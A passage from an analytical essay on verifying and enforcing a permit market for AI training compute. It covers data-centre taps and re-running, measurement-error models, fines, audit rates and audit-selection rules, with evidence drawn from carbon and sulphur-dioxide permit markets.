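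Sealed processors are also years away. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop in-chip mechanisms, and that it would take four more years before enough chips had them. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, one version could be ready sooner, because engineers could probably design and test it in under two years and then fit it to existing chips.

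Much of the 2026 research tries to avoid waiting for new chips. Cankaya (2026), in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, proposes a system that rival states could quickly add to existing data centres, using network taps and re-running. Several related papers fill in the parts, and the process goes roughly like this:

1. The verifier puts a tap on every link between the data centre and the outside world.
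2. The tap records a cryptographic fingerprint of the encrypted traffic. The fingerprint doesn't reveal the contents, but the lab can't change them later without breaking the match.
3. The lab keeps the readable data itself. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* describes how the verifier can later demand a random part of it, which the lab enters into a secure environment that both sides have checked.
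4. That environment re-runs the declared work and compares the results with the traffic.

*Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* adds a measure of how much information from undeclared work could still be hidden in the outputs. The better the declared computation predicts each output, the less of this information the output can carry.

Taps at the edge of a data centre are an awkward fit for a permit market, because a lab owes permits for training compute even if the results never leave the building. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), which aims at clusters of 100,000 chips and more, acknowledges that such taps prevent the removal of results from covert work but do not directly prevent the work itself. Taps inside the cluster would help, because they can capture the data that chips exchange during training. *Verifying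 International Agreements on AI* (2025) considers taps between individual chips very difficult to install. Taps between servers are easier to install but reveal less. Training spread over many sites may also escape monitoring built around large clusters.

All of this is still research. Cankaya calls the system overview a working draft and asks specialists to point out its mistakes. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) judges that verifying compliance with rules on AI in data centres could be possible within a few years, given serious effort, including building special verification hardware and a data centre that both sides trust. A domestic regulator has an easier job than a treaty body because it can demand documents and send inspectors under its own laws.

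### Checking who rents the chips

In June, CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, wrote that American cloud providers had no binding duty to verify their customers or to share customer information with the government. In November the United States introduced customer checks for part of the market, but for national security, not to cap compute.

The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs American export controls, issued *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) as an interim final rule. The rule requires a licence to supply advanced chips to overseas data centres that will provide significant computing power to companies headquartered in China and certain other countries. Data centres that already serve such companies have 90 days to get a licence. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) confirms that the rule took effect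 on 19 November.

The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of the chips' combined speed, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). It applies across linked data centres, so a customer can't avoid it by splitting a rental among them. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, puts the threshold at about 760 H100s. At the speed assumed earlier, 760 chips running all year would do almost exactly one permit's worth of compute.

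Chip suppliers have to keep records of how a data centre checks its customers, including who owns those customers. If the data centre refuses to provide this information, the law presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use, as Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains. Similarly, if a lab or its provider withheld chip records, a permit regulator could assume that the chips had trained models at full speed all year and demand permits for that much compute.

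The rule has gaps that matter for a permit market. It is based on how much computing power a customer can access rather than how much the customer uses for training. ChinaTalk notes that the rule doesn't currently cover data centres inside the United States, where a domestic permit scheme would need records most. It also exempts chips that only run commercial recommender systems, which choose what a shopper or social media user sees next, so officials still have to find out what the chips are used for. ChinaTalk also doubts that the Commerce Department will enforce the rule.

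Other governments may collect more direct evidence. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that Malaysia plans to make data centres disclose their chip imports and power use.

### Estimates from outside

Outside researchers can estimate the compute used in a training run from published details of the model. A common rule of thumb is six operations per parameter (one of the model's internal numbers) for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training data. A model with 2 trillion parameters and 50 trillion tokens would take about 6 × 10^26 FLOP, or 60 permits' worth. A lab can prevent this estimate by publishing neither number. Even with both, the estimate leaves out experiments and failed runs, which also need permits when the permits cover a lab's total compute for the year.

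Outside estimates can also change a lot as methods improve. In April 2026, ChinaTalk estimated that rented chips abroad made up more than a third of China's AI compute. By November, using a new model, it put the share at about a fifth. Some of the drop may be real, and these estimates measure a country's rented share rather than a lab's training total, but a regulator should be wary of fining anyone based on such figures.

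### A model of measurement error

To compare designs, the regulator needs to express all this uncertainty as a number. A simple model is

M = T × e^ε

where M is measured compute, T is true compute and ε is a random error that follows a normal distribution (the bell curve) with mean zero and standard deviation s. The error multiplies the true value because the estimate is itself a product of chips, time, speed and utilisation. If the regulator guesses utilisation 20% too high, its estimate comes out 20% too high for a small lab and a large one alike.

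A 95% range for the true value runs from M / e^(1.96s) to M × e^(1.96s). With s = 0.3, the factor is 1.8, so a measurement of 60 permits' worth of compute gives a range of 33 to 108. With s = 0.7, the factor is 3.9 and the range is 15 to 237, whose upper end is well above the cap for the whole industry. Both values of s are assumptions rather than estimates from data on real labs, with 0.3 representing fairly good records and 0.7 a rough outside estimate.

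The model also helps decide where better measurement is worth paying for. When independent errors multiply, their squared spreads add. Suppose the spread is 0.02 for the number of chips, 0.02 for the time, 0.25 for utilisation and 0.15 for the share of work that was training. The total is

s = √(0.02² + 0.02² + 0.25² + 0.15²) ≈ 0.29

Counting the chips perfectly would leave the error in this estimate at 0.29, while halving the error in utilisation would cut it to 0.20. A chip register would therefore do little to make the estimate more precise, though it is useful for establishing which chips exist.

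Suppose the regulator disbelieves a report only if it falls outside the 95% range. The table shows how much a lab that reports 60 permits' worth of compute must actually use before the regulator has an even chance of noticing.

| Spread s | Range factor | True use, in permits | Hidden compute, in permits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 3.9 | 237 | 177 |
| 0.3 | 1.8 | 108 | 48 |
| 0.1 | 1.2 | 73 | 13 |
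| 0.025 | 1.05 | 63 | 3 |

The regulator cannot detect Lab A's three hidden permits at any realistic level of measurement error. It could disbelieve reports at a smaller gap between reported and measured compute, but this would cause more false alarms.

In this model, adding up the labs' measurements overstates their total compute on average. M is as likely to be too high as too low, but the overestimates are larger, so the average measurement is e^(s²/2) times the true value, which is about 5% too high at s = 0.3 and 28% too high at s = 0.7. If all three labs complied exactly with the cap of 150, the sum of their measurements would average 157 at s = 0.3 and 192 at s = 0.7. The regulator should correct for this before concluding that the industry has broken the cap.

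#### What more sources can and can't fix

Combining independent measurements reduces random error, because readings that are too high partly cancel those that are too low. If the regulator averages the logarithms of n independent measurements with the same spread s, the spread of the result is s/√n. Four sources with s = 0.3 give a spread of 0.15, and the range factor falls from 1.8 to about 1.3. The regulator would need 144 such sources to reach 0.025, where A's violation starts to become detectable.

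When sources differ in quality, each should be weighted in proportion to 1/s². Adding an outside estimate with s = 0.7 to records with s = 0.3 lowers the spread only to 0.28. Sources are also rarely independent. If the errors of four sources with s = 0.3 have a correlation of 0.5, perhaps because all four rely on the same guess about utilisation, combining them lowers the spread to 0.24, rather than the 0.15 that independent errors would give. Adding more sources of this kind would never bring it below 0.21.

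Bias is worse, because the lab can cause it. With a bias b, the model becomes

log M = log T + b + ε

Averaging over more sources shrinks the random error ε but does not change the bias b. Suppose the regulator has meters, bills and chip counts, all accurate on average, but takes the split between training and serving from A's own log. If A does 63 permits' worth of training but logs three of them as serving, b is log(60/63), or about −0.05, in every source. Each measurement then centres on 60, the amount A reported. With 144 such sources, the regulator would get a range of about 57 to 63 and be very confident in an estimate that is three permits too low.

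Agreement between sources is therefore reassuring only if the lab would have had to falsify each one separately. Comparing electricity and billing records can expose a lab that altered its bills, but not a mistake that both records inherited from the log. To find such a mistake, the regulator would do better to spend its money on re-running log entries than on another meter. A simulation should likewise draw ε at random and let the lab choose b.

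### Confidentiality and surveillance

Collecting better evidence reveals more about the labs and their customers. Ansari gathers the main objections from earlier work. Monitoring could expose personal data and trade secrets, conflict with privacy law, and create a tool that a corrupt or oppressive government could abuse. Established firms might also influence the regulator and use control over compute to keep out rivals. Ansari thinks perfect privacy and perfect verification are incompatible, and doesn't expect engineering alone to resolve the conflict.

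But a permit market needs much less information than these objections imply. To check whether a lab holds enough permits, the regulator needs only the lab's total compute for the year and a way to verify it. Ansari describes a proposal in which cloud providers add up each customer's chip-hours and issue a warning when the total reaches set fractions of a threshold, without looking at the customer's data or code. Providers already know most of this, so the extra loss of privacy is small for a large AI company and almost zero for everyone below the threshold.

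Checking the split between training and serving is more intrusive, because somebody has to look at the work itself. Several designs try to limit what the checker learns:

- A trusted execution environment, a protected area inside a chip, can vouch for what it ran without revealing the contents. Ansari reports that current versions on AI chips don't support jobs that run across many chips, as all frontier training does.
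- A zero-knowledge proof demonstrates mathematically that a claim is true and reveals nothing else. It is still too slow for large training runs.
- *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes processors that keep detailed "receipts" of what a chip did and turn them into a simple claim on the device, so that only the claim leaves it. This needs the special hardware that is still years away.
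- Re-running a random sample in a sealed environment exposes only the sample, and only to equipment that both sides have inspected.

The last of these looks most promising for a market that has to start soon, but it still depends on the environment being as sealed as its designers intend.

Concerns about concentrated power apply more to the ability to shut down chips than to the ability to measure their use. Some proposals would let an authority disable chips remotely, though Ansari considers the main obstacle to these proposals political. A permit market doesn't need remote shutdown because it can fine violators afterward. Legally separating the power to measure compute from any power to shut it off would address much of the concern, although a regulator that knows where every advanced chip is would still be powerful.

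Reporting compute can expose trade secrets even if the regulator never sees any code. Rivals would learn from a monthly compute figure when a lab had begun training its next large model, and they could learn the same from its permit purchases. The regulator could keep the monthly figures confidential and publish only yearly totals after the year has ended, but outside researchers would then have less data to check its work against.

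## Setting fines and the audit rate

A lab that wants to use one more unit of training compute (the amount one permit covers) can buy a permit or hide the extra use. A permit costs the market price, but a lab that hides the use pays nothing unless the regulator proves the violation, which imprecise measurement will often prevent.

### When honesty costs less

Suppose a permit costs $30 million and the regulator proves one violation in ten. A fine of $200 million per hidden unit then costs the lab an average of $20 million for each unit it hides, which is $10 million less than the permit. The fine has to reach $300 million before buying the permit is as cheap as hiding the unit.

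To put this generally, let q be the compute a lab uses, n the permits it holds after trading and v = q − n its hidden compute. The permit price is p, the detection probability is d, and F(v) is the total fine on v hidden units. If B(q) is the value the lab gets from its compute and it started the year with n₀ permits, its average profit is

B(q) − p × (n − n₀) − d × F(q − n)

Suppose the lab buys one more permit without changing its compute. It pays p and lowers its expected fine by d × F′(v), where F′(v) is the marginal fine, the fine on one more hidden unit. It is worth buying permits as long as they cost less than the fines they avoid, so a lab that hides anything ends up where

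p = d × F′(v)

It hides compute until the expected marginal fine equals the permit price. If the expected marginal fine is at least the price from the first hidden unit, and doesn't fall after that, the lab hides nothing. The condition for full honesty is therefore

F′(0) ≥ p / d

The condition for compliance comes from research on pollution permits. Malik (1990), in *Markets for Pollution Control when Firms Are Noncompliant*, showed that a firm will break the rules if the expected marginal fine on a vanishingly small violation is below the permit price. *Endogenous Monitoring and Enforcement of a Transferable Emissions Permit System*, by Stranlund and Dhanda, shows that when fines rise ever more steeply with the size of the violation, a firm complies if and only if the expected marginal fine on the first unit of violation is at least the permit price.

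The profit formula assumes that labs are risk-neutral (they care only about the average outcome). Malik's condition for the first unit doesn't need this assumption, because the fine on a tiny violation is also tiny. A lab that dislikes risk would start hiding at the same point, but would then hide less than the formula predicts.

In both models, an audit always reveals the truth. An audit of a lab's compute may not, so the detection probability d is the audit rate times the chance that an audit proves the violation. If the regulator audits half the labs each year and an audit proves hidden compute one time in five, d is 0.1. Auditing every lab every year would only raise d to 0.2, and raising it further would require better evidence.

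The lab also chooses how much compute to use. An extra unit is worth B′(q) and, if the lab hides it, adds d × F′(v) to the expected fine, so the lab adds compute until the two are equal. Since d × F′(v) also equals p, B′(q) = p, which is the same rule an honest lab follows. Tougher enforcement makes a cheating lab buy more permits, but the lab trains less only if the permit price rises.

Stranlund and Dhanda draw a further conclusion, which they call surprising. If two firms face the same fines and the same detection probability, they hide the same amount, however different their costs. Each can avoid a fine by buying a permit at the same price, so each stops hiding at the same point. (This matters for deciding whom to audit.)

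### Solving the three-lab market

Suppose that when a lab already uses q units, one more unit is worth 100 − q to lab A, 80 − q to lab B and 60 − q to lab C, in millions of dollars. These values are invented and replace the earlier assumption of 60 permits' worth for A. The cap is 150 permits, and each lab takes the permit price as given.

If everyone complies, each lab uses compute until one more unit is worth only the permit price, p. A uses 100 − p, B uses 80 − p and C uses 60 − p, for a total of 240 − 3p. Setting this equal to 150 gives a price of 30. The labs use 70, 50 and 30 units.

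Now let the detection probability be 0.1 and the marginal fine 100 + 10v, so that the fine on each extra hidden unit rises as the violation grows. The expected marginal fine is 10 + v. At a price of 30 the first hidden unit costs a lab only 10 on average, so all three labs start hiding compute and buy fewer permits, and the price falls. The new price follows in three steps:

1. Each lab hides compute until 10 + v = p, so v = p − 10.
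2. Each lab needs permits only for the rest. A buys (100 − p) − (p − 10) = 110 − 2p, B buys 90 − 2p and C buys 70 − 2p.
3. Together they buy 270 − 6p permits. Setting this equal to 150 gives p = 20.

At this price each lab hides 10 units. The labs use 80, 60 and 40 units, a total of 180, which is 20% above the cap. Each saves $200 million by not buying permits for the hidden units and faces an expected fine of $150 million (a 10% chance of $1.5 billion), so cheating leaves it $50 million better off on average.

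With the same fines, full compliance requires a detection probability of 0.3, because 0.3 × 100 equals the full-compliance price of 30. The last column of the table shows how large the fine on the first unit would have to be if the regulator couldn't improve detection.

| Detection probability | Permit price ($m) | Hidden units per lab | Total use | First-unit fine needed for honesty ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
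| 0.05 | 13.3 | 16.7 | 200 | 600 |
| 0.1 | 20 | 10 | 180 | 300 |
| 0.2 | 26.7 | 3.3 | 160 | 150 |
| 0.3 | 30 | 0 | 150 | 100 |

The slope of the fine matters as well as its starting point. If the fine were a flat 100 per unit and the detection probability were 0.1, no lab would pay more than 10 for a permit. The price would fall to 10, and the labs would use 210 units. A flat fine that is too low makes the cap work like a tax equal to the expected fine.

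### A low price is no proof of an easy cap

Weak enforcement lowers the permit price, because labs that can hide compute need fewer permits. A regulator who sees the price drop from 30 to 20 could easily mistake this for a sign that labs have little trouble meeting the cap.

Market data would not reveal this mistake. The cheating labs hold 70, 50 and 30 permits, as many as the honest ones did. If the labs were honest but each unit of compute had become worth 10 less to them, the price would also be 20 and they would hold the same numbers of permits. Only measuring actual compute can distinguish the two cases, but A's true use is just 14% above its reported use, well within the error of fairly good records.

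If the regulator cuts the cap from 150 permits to 120, the price rises to 25 and each lab hides 15 units. Total use falls only from 180 to 165, because extra cheating offsets half of the cut. A tighter cap therefore needs stronger enforcement.

The low price can also lead the regulator to set the fine too low. At a price of 20 and a detection probability of 0.1, the honesty condition seems to require a first-unit fine of 200. But if the regulator sets that fine without changing the slope, the labs buy more permits, the price rises to 25, and each lab still hides 5 units. Raising the fine to 250 pushes the price to 27.5 and leaves 2.5 hidden units per lab. The regulator should instead base the fine on the price it expects under full compliance. It can't observe that price, so it has to estimate it.

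The regulator could instead set the fine as a multiple of the permit price. Stranlund and Chavez (2000), in *Effective enforcement of a transferable emissions permit system with a self-reporting requirement*, find that tying penalties to the price can steady the monitoring effort needed for full compliance. If the fine is k × p per unit, the honesty condition becomes d × k ≥ 1, and the price drops out. At a detection probability of 0.1, a fine of ten times the price is enough whether permits cost $20 million or $200 million. But if the regulator has overestimated detection and the true probability is 0.08, hiding is cheaper than buying at any price, so demand for permits collapses, and the price and the fine fall with it. A fixed minimum fine would prevent this.

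Malik shows that noncompliance lowers the permit price if the chance of an audit is constant or depends only on the size of the violation. Under other audit rules, he can't rule out a higher price. For example, if labs with many permits seemed trustworthy and attracted fewer audits, a cheating lab might buy more permits than an honest one, which could raise the price. Trading would also no longer reliably move compute to the lab that values it most.

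His other warning applies directly to AI. When a market has only a few firms, one firm's cheating can noticeably change the price for all of them. Suppose the regulator catches lab A, which then expects much closer scrutiny and stops hiding compute. A now needs 78 permits, so the price rises from 20 to 22, and B and C respond by hiding 12 units each instead of 10. Total hidden compute falls by only 6 units, even though A has stopped hiding 10.

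With so few labs, a large one would probably notice its own effect on the permit price, which the solution above ignores. Malik (2001), in *Further Results on Permit Markets with Market Power and Cheating*, shows that a firm with market power may hold more permits than it needs, which keeps them from its rivals. He also finds that some cheating can then be socially desirable, because it partly offsets the distortion. That result concerns pollution, and it would do little to reassure a regulator who wants a firm limit on compute. Chavez and Stranlund (2003) add that with market power, compliance also depends on who initially receives the permits.

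### Why regulators can't just raise the fine

In theory, a regulator can make up for any detection rate with a large enough fine. At a detection probability of 0.01, the three-lab market needs a first-unit fine of $3 billion, but in practice several things stop fines from getting that high.

#### Legal ceilings

Suppose the law limits a fine to 3% of a lab's yearly revenue. For a lab with revenue of $20 billion, that is $600 million. If permits cost $20 million each, hiding 30 units saves the lab $600 million, so a lab certain to be caught would still break even. At a detection probability of 0.1, the expected fine is at most $60 million, the price of three permits.

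A ceiling on the total fine also changes which violations are profitable. With a marginal fine of 100 + 10v, the total reaches $600 million at just under five hidden units, so a lab that hides 50 units faces the same fine as one that hides five. A lab that has decided to hide five therefore has no reason to stop there unless larger violations are easier to detect. They usually are, but even with fairly good records, a lab reporting 60 units still has an even chance of hiding 48. The regulator therefore has to deter the largest violation a lab might get away with, and meeting the condition for the first unit is no longer enough.

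A ceiling tied to revenue is especially weak against new labs. A start-up with investors' money, a lot of chips and $1 billion in revenue would face a maximum fine of $30 million, the price of one and a half permits.

The EU carbon market has separate penalties for false reports. In *Policing carbon markets*, Calel, Dechêzlepretre and Venmans (2023) found that maximum fines for misreporting ranged from nothing to €15 million, and maximum prison sentences from nothing to ten years. Even the highest fine would be about the price of a single permit in the three-lab market. Prison might well deter executives more, but a court would have to find that a particular person lied, which is harder to prove than a gap in a lab's total.

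#### Insolvency

If permits are priced at $30 million per unit and the detection probability is 0.1, deterring a lab from hiding ten units takes a fine of $3 billion, which could bankrupt a lab that has spent its money on chips. A fine larger than the lab's assets deters no more than one that takes everything the lab has. The regulator could ask for a deposit or a guarantee from investors before a large training run, although this would make it harder for small labs to enter.

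#### Reluctance to use the fine

A severe fine deters labs only if they believe the regulator will impose it. In interviews with Calel and colleagues, some carbon regulators were wary of fighting too many legal battles over fines and often preferred to work with polluters to bring them into compliance. A government that sees its leading AI lab as an asset in an international race would probably be even more reluctant to fine it.

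This reluctance adds another probability to the formula, the chance that the regulator collects a fine it could impose. Suppose that chance is only one in six. The detection probability of 0.1 is then effectively about 0.017, and the fine needed in the three-lab market rises from $300 million to $1.8 billion per hidden unit. A smaller fine that the regulator always collects may work better than a huge one that it hesitates to use.

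#### Delay

An audit and the court case after it can take years. If the lab pays t years later and discounts future money at a rate r, the condition becomes

F′(0) ≥ p × (1 + r)^t / d

With a discount rate of 20% and a delay of three years, the first-unit fine needed at d = 0.1 rises from $300 million to about $518 million. Fast-growing labs may discount the future more heavily, because being first with a model can bring in the money that later pays the fine. The formula leaves this out unless the regulator counts the value of the lead as part of the gain from hiding.

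### Surrendering the missing permits later

A fine punishes a lab but doesn't bring total compute back under the cap. Many permit schemes therefore also require the violator to surrender the missing permits later, which is called a make-good duty. *Risk-Neutral Pricing of Financial Instruments in Emission Markets* (Howison and Schwarz, 2010) describes the carbon-market version, called "withdrawal". The firm pays the fine and loses one permit from its next allocation for each unit of emissions its permits didn't cover.

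For hidden compute this adds surprisingly little deterrence, because the lab loses the permits only if the regulator catches it. If the next period's permits will cost p₂, the honesty condition becomes

F′(0) + p₂ ≥ p / d

With both prices at 30 and a detection probability of 0.1, the fine needed falls from 300 to 270, though discounting would make the reduction smaller. The duty also makes up for only the violations that the regulator proves, which would average three of the 30 hidden units in the three-lab market. Recovering all 30 on average would take ten permits for every proven unit, so a lab caught hiding 10 units would owe 100 permits, more than it uses in a year.

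A make-good duty works much better on a lab that openly reports a permit shortfall, because detection is then certain and, without the duty, the lab could treat the fine as a price for exceeding the cap. If the fine were $50 million and the missing permits cost $80 million, every lab would rather pay the fine. Under the duty, a lab that pays the fine must still obtain the permits.

This suggests separate penalties for an admitted shortage and for a false report. The penalty for an admitted shortage only has to be high enough that buying permits on time is the better choice. It should also stay below the expected penalty for hiding the same compute, so that a lab that has miscalculated has a reason to report the shortage. Stranlund and Chavez find that requiring firms to report their own emissions can save the regulator monitoring costs.

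Making a lab surrender its missing permits later is also a weaker remedy for compute than for carbon. Carbon dioxide builds up in the atmosphere, so emitting a tonne less next year largely makes up for emitting a tonne too many this year. But a lab that trains a model early keeps the model, whatever permits it surrenders afterward. If the cap is falling quickly, the late surrender can also push up the permit price for labs that complied. For example, if next year's cap is 50 permits, a lab that owes 10 removes a fifth of the supply.

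### Compliance in Europe's carbon market

The EU carbon market is a rare test of how much fines matter, because 31 national regulators enforced the same rules in different ways. Calel and colleagues studied its record from 2005 to 2020. The market covers more than 12,000 plants and other fixed sources of emissions. Each must file a yearly emissions report, approved by an outside auditor, and then surrender enough permits to cover the emissions it reported.

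Compliance was high. Officially, 22% of installations fell short in 2005, when many countries were still setting up their permit registries, but the average after that was 1.2% a year. Calel and colleagues get 4% when they apply the legal definition to the public data. Most of the difference is because regulators let installations use extra permits they had surrendered earlier, or quietly accepted late permits.

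Enforcement, however, was rare. The fine was €40 for each missing tonne until 2007 and €100 from 2008, later rising with inflation. By the official count, plants should have owed €13 billion in fines, excluding 2005. The researchers could verify €2.1 billion of that. They warn that some cases were still in court, some records were not public, and some fines went unpaid because of bankruptcy, so the true gap may be smaller.

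The size of the fine, the probability of enforcement and their product (the expected fine) jointly account for only 12% of the variation in non-compliance. The expected fine alone accounts for 7%. Countries that punished more did tend to have fewer violations, with a strong rank correlation of −0.81. But where there was full compliance, there was nothing to punish, so the researchers had to assume a probability of enforcement. They set it at 100%, which builds some of the correlation into the data.

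Other methods did no better. If public shaming works through reputation, it should have more effect on companies listed on a stock exchange, but Calel and colleagues found no such difference. Of the three monitoring powers they tested, only the regulator's power to inspect sites had a statistically significant link to more truthful-looking reports, and they caution against making much of that single result.

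High compliance with little enforcement is common in environmental regulation and is known as Harrington's paradox. In this case, plants may have complied simply because they had little to gain by not doing so. Emissions over the whole period amounted to only 94.6% of the available permits, so complying was often cheap. A plant that surrendered too few permits still owed the rest the next year, so it gained little more than a delay. Calel and colleagues doubt that the regulators' relaxed approach will be enough once caps tighten.

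More importantly for compute, these compliance rates measure whether plants surrendered permits for the emissions they *reported*, so a plant that reported too little could still count as compliant. In the three-lab market, labs hiding 30 units would have a compliance rate of 100%.

The researchers looked for false reports using Benford's law, which describes a pattern in the first digits of many kinds of data. About 30% of the numbers begin with a 1, for example, and invented figures often break the pattern. Reports across the whole market fitted it fairly well. After the fine for missing permits rose in 2008, however, signs of misreporting increased slightly among small plants, which have looser measurement rules, and decreased among large ones. This evidence is only suggestive, because permits also became scarcer that year and the method can't identify which plants lied. But it is consistent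 with the worry that raising the fine for admitted shortages, without improving measurement, leads plants to hide shortages with false reports.

The American market for sulphur dioxide permits had almost perfect compliance, probably because of how emissions were measured. Murphy and Stranlund (2004), in *Direct and Market Effects of Enforcing Emissions Trading Programs*, attribute the compliance mainly to the monitors that every source had to run continuously and the system for transmitting their data. Compute has no tamper-resistant equivalent yet.

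### Testing the theory in the laboratory

Researchers can rarely see how much firms hide in real markets, but they can in an experiment. Murphy and Stranlund ran 27 sessions with 153 students at the University of Massachusetts. In each session, eight people earned money by producing an imaginary good and traded permits to produce it. They could produce more than their permits allowed, but a computer audited each person with a known probability of 35% or 70%. The instructions didn't mention pollution, so views about the environment were unlikely to affect the results.

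The main predictions held up. Tougher enforcement raised the average permit price by 2.56 experimental dollars and reduced violations. It had no measurable direct effect on how much people produced; they produced less only because permits cost more. More frequent audits and higher fines worked equally well when the expected marginal fine was the same. This suggests that a regulator with a small audit budget could raise fines instead, until it reaches a ceiling on fines.

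In the three-lab market, raising the detection probability from 0.1 to 0.2 would end all cheating if the permit price stayed at 20. But the price rises to 26.7, which makes hiding more attractive and cancels a third of the improvement. The experiment also measured this offset. Theory predicted that the price rise would cancel 58% of the direct effect of enforcement on violations, but with the students it cancelled 18%. The net reduction in violations was still close to the prediction because the direct effect was also weaker than expected. The offset was larger for whether people cheated at all, averaging 43% of the direct effect.

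The fines were so low that the theory predicted everyone would cheat, yet people complied in 27% of cases. Predicted buyers of permits also cheated by almost 0.9 units more on average than predicted sellers, although the theory predicts no difference. If labs behave similarly, those that start with few permits may need more attention.

In *A Laboratory Investigation of Compliance Behavior under Tradable Emissions Rights*, Murphy and Stranlund (2005) repeated the design with 176 students and compared it with fixed, non-tradable limits. How much people gained from extra production again made no difference to how much they cheated under trading, but under fixed limits those who gained most cheated significantly more.

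The three labs show why. If each had a fixed limit of 50 units, with the same fines and detection probability of 0.1, A would hide 20 units, B would hide 10 and C would hide none. Total compute use would be 180 units, the same as with trading, but the regulator would know to audit A first. With trading, each lab hides 10 units, so a lab's demand for compute no longer helps the regulator choose which lab to audit.

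The participants were students playing for about $14 on top of a $7 attendance fee. They knew the exact odds of an audit, and audits always revealed the truth. A lab has to guess the odds, has billions of dollars at stake and can pay experts to make its records look right. The lowest audit probability in the experiments, 35%, was higher than the detection probability that restores honesty in the three-lab market. The experiments therefore provide no evidence on whether a 1% chance of a ruinous fine would deter anyone.

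## Deciding whom to audit

Under permit trading, a lab's demand for compute doesn't indicate how much it hides, so the regulator has to choose whom to audit on some other basis. It can pick labs at random, audit every training run above a certain size, audit when measured and reported compute differ, or go by each lab's record.

### By lot

A lab can't influence whether a lottery picks it for an audit. Random audits also show how common violations are among labs in general, which audits of suspects do not, though three labs are a tiny sample.

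If the detection probability is d each year, the chance of catching a lab at least once in c years of cheating is

1 − (1 − d)^c

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) works through an example from data protection. An auditor checks 8 of a company's 20 controls and recognises a deficiency 80% of the time. The chance of catching a given deficiency is therefore 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 in one audit, and 0.686 over three yearly audits. The book advises improving recognition, or choosing the eight controls better, before hiring more auditors. In the formula, 10% more checks helps exactly as much as a 10% increase in the recognition rate, so the advice depends on automated checks costing less than auditors.

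With an annual detection probability of 0.1, the regulator has a 27% chance of catching a lab that hides compute three years in a row, but only a 10% chance of catching one that hides it once, to train its most important model.

Audits that reach back in time would help with this. *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement* (Cason and Gangadharan, 2006) describes an earlier experiment in which a discovered violation led to audits of other years. When the audits covered future years, people cheated until they were caught, then reported honestly for the two periods in which they expected scrutiny. Audits of past years produced more compliance, since people couldn't avoid penalties by changing their behavior after being caught. Pollution regulators can seldom use this method because nobody can go back and measure last year's emissions. A compute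 regulator could, if labs had to keep logs they can't alter. If it audited one lab in ten each year and covered three years of logs each time, each year's violation would have three chances of being found, for a total probability of 27%.

Shallow audits may reduce compliance. Beer, Erard and colleagues (2025), in *Tax Audits and Their Effects on Tax Compliance*, found that face-to-face audits generally made taxpayers much more compliant afterward, while cheaper audits by post sometimes made them less compliant. A taxpayer who passes a shallow check may learn what it misses. Baris, Gupta and Araral (2025), in *Discretionary Enforcement and Strategic Compliance*, conclude that when regulators have limited capacity and firms can game detection, improving inspections deters more than adding inspections or raising fines.

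### Every run above a size

*Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for licensing advanced AI, would let the licensing agency audit large data centres randomly or routinely. According to the proposal, large-scale training would be quite hard to hide because only a few data centres can do it. That claim is plausible when an entire run is secret, but less plausible when lab A hides 10 units behind 70 declared ones in a data centre the regulator already knows about.

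If the regulator chooses whom to audit by the reported size of a run, a lab can avoid the audit by under-reporting, which is the violation the audit should find. The regulator should instead use a measure the lab can't lower by misreporting, such as its number of registered chips.

Research on tax audits recommends auditing low reports rather than high ones. Reinganum and Wilde (1985), in *Income Tax Compliance in a Principal-Agent Framework*, compared random audits with a cutoff rule, under which the tax authority audits everyone who reports less than a set income and nobody else. They showed that random audits never do better than a well-chosen cutoff, and that with fixed taxes and fines, a cutoff is the cheapest way to get truthful reports. Someone with a low income gains nothing by lying, because an audit is certain, and someone with a high income can't claim a very low one without being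 audited. Engineering & Science (1986), Caltech's magazine, pointed out that, oddly, the authority audits only people with no incentive to lie.

Auditing every lab that reports less than a single cutoff would work badly. Labs owe more permits when they report more use, so a lab above the cutoff can save permits by reporting exactly the cutoff, and it won't be audited. Suppose the cutoff is 50 units. Lab C uses 30, reports it honestly and is audited every year. Lab A uses 70, reports 50 and saves 20 permits, worth $600 million at $30 million each, without risking an audit.

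Tax authorities have to use one cutoff for many people they know little about, but a compute regulator knows roughly how large each lab is. Macho-Stadler and Pérez-Castrillo (2000), in *Auditing with Signals*, studied an authority that also sees a signal correlated with true income. Without the signal, the rule that raises the most revenue favours the rich, as the cutoff favours lab A, but the signal can reverse this bias. A compute regulator can use its own measurement as the signal, and the natural rule is to audit a lab whose report falls too far below that measurement.

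### When measured and reported compute disagree

Tax agencies already use a similar method. Di Gregorio and Paradisi (2022) cite an OECD account of how agencies in Australia, Germany, New Zealand and the United States would audit businesses whose accounting ratios fell outside the usual range for their industry.

Suppose the regulator audits any lab whose measured compute exceeds its report by a factor of more than k. The measurement has the random error assumed earlier, a normal error in the logarithm with spread s. If T is the lab's true compute and R its report, the chance of an audit is

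1 − Φ( ln(k × R / T) / s )

where Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below z. Take k = 1.5 and s = 0.3. For an honest lab R equals T, and ln(1.5) / 0.3 is 1.35, so the measurement has to be 1.35 standard deviations too high to cause an audit. This happens 9% of the time. For a lab that reports half its use, k × R / T is 0.75, and the regulator audits it unless the measurement is at least 0.96 standard deviations too low. The chance of an audit is 83%. If the spread is 0.7, the same trigger leads to an audit of 28% of honest labs and only 66% of labs that report half.

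An audit of an honest lab is a false alarm, and cheating that doesn't trigger an audit is a missed violation. The table shows that the regulator can reduce one only by accepting more of the other.

| Trigger k | Audits of honest labs, s = 0.3 | Audits of labs reporting half, s = 0.3 | Audits of honest labs, s = 0.7 | Audits of labs reporting half, s = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 27% | 96% | 40% | 77% |
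| 1.5 | 9% | 83% | 28% | 66% |
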